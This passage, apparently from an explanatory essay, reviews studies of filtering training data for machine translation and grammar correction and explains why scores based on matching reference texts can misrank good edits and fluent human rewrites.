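Wu and colleagues did control for the amount of data. They sorted paragraphs by how similar in meaning the human translations were, then trained on equal numbers of examples from each group. For French, mT5 scored 19.5 when trained on the least similar translations, 34.7 on the middle group and 35.0 on the most similar. When translators compared output from training on the most and least similar groups, they preferred the most similar group's output in 75.8% of comparisons and the least similar group's in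 10.8%.

Low-agreement paragraphs, whose translations differ widely, may be poor training data on their own, but removing them from the whole collection brought no clear benefit. In French, removing them, about 13% of the paragraphs, raised mT5's score from 42.8 to 44.3, but translators preferred the unfiltered model 37.8% of the time and the filtered one 36.1%. In Russian, removing them lowered the score from 33.6 to 33.1.

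Filtering out careless people may be safer than filtering out difficult texts. In a simulation, *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimated how attentive each artificial user was and kept the top 80%. Preference training on the smaller dataset raised the average reward by more than 10%. But a single reward model supplied the attentive users' preferences, so they all agreed. Real editors can pay attention and still disagree, so such a filter could wrongly exclude the dissenting pharmacist as careless.

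Another option is to check each edit for validity. In *JELV*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four language models write extra corrections for 38,692 English sentences that each had one human correction. A trained classifier then removed edits that were ungrammatical, changed the meaning or didn't improve fluency, which cut the average number of corrections per sentence from 11.5 to 3.9. The researchers retrained eight grammar-correction systems on the filtered corrections, and all eight improved by 0.15 to 0.47 points on a standard score. The unfiltered corrections gave smaller gains or none. The gains were larger on the researchers' own score, but that score uses the same classifier, so it partly rewards systems for learning to make edits the classifier accepts.

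### What a matching score leaves out

Most of these comparisons score a model by how closely its output matches human reference texts. This can penalise a good edit more heavily than no edit. Suppose the reference leaflet is 111, with all three edits. One model makes edits A and C but writes "with a meal" instead of "with food". Another makes A and C but omits the advice about food. The first has one edit that doesn't match and one missing edit, so its precision and recall are both 2/3 and its F0.5 is 0.67. The second has only a missing edit, so its precision is 1 and its F0.5 is 0.91. Most editors who wanted the advice would surely prefer the first leaflet.

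More references reduce this problem, but Choshen and Abend's estimates suggest that nobody could collect enough to remove it. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (Labib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 74% of GPT-4o's corrections that differed from the reference were equally valid or better.

Scores based on matching references can rank good human writing below a machine's. Zhan and colleagues compared several scores with people's rankings of twelve sets of corrections by grammar-correction systems. For ERRANT, a widely used score based on matching edits, the correlation was 0.63, but it fell to −0.53 when they added two sets of fluent corrections by people. People ranked the fluent rewrites highly, but the rewrites changed too much to match the references.

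The MuCGEC references are closer to the learners' sentences than the Lang-8 corrections are, with similarity scores of 0.90 and 0.82 on Ye and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1. Training on the correction closest to each learner's sentence therefore moves a model towards the light editing that scores well on the test. Part of its higher score may come from matching the reviewers' editing style more closely, which wouldn't help a user who wants heavier editing.

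Literary translation has a similar problem. *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (Thai, Karpinska and colleagues, 2022) found that expert translators preferred human translations to machine ones 84% of the time, but the best automatic metrics didn't correlate with those preferences. Large BLEU differences did match preferences in Wu and colleagues' results, where translators clearly preferred the model that scored about four points higher on the paragraphs they judged. They split almost evenly when the gap was 0.4 points.

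In these studies, no one asked the people whose texts had trained a model whether they would accept its new output. Wu and colleagues came closest by asking other translators to choose between two outputs, but a translator can prefer one and still want to rewrite it.
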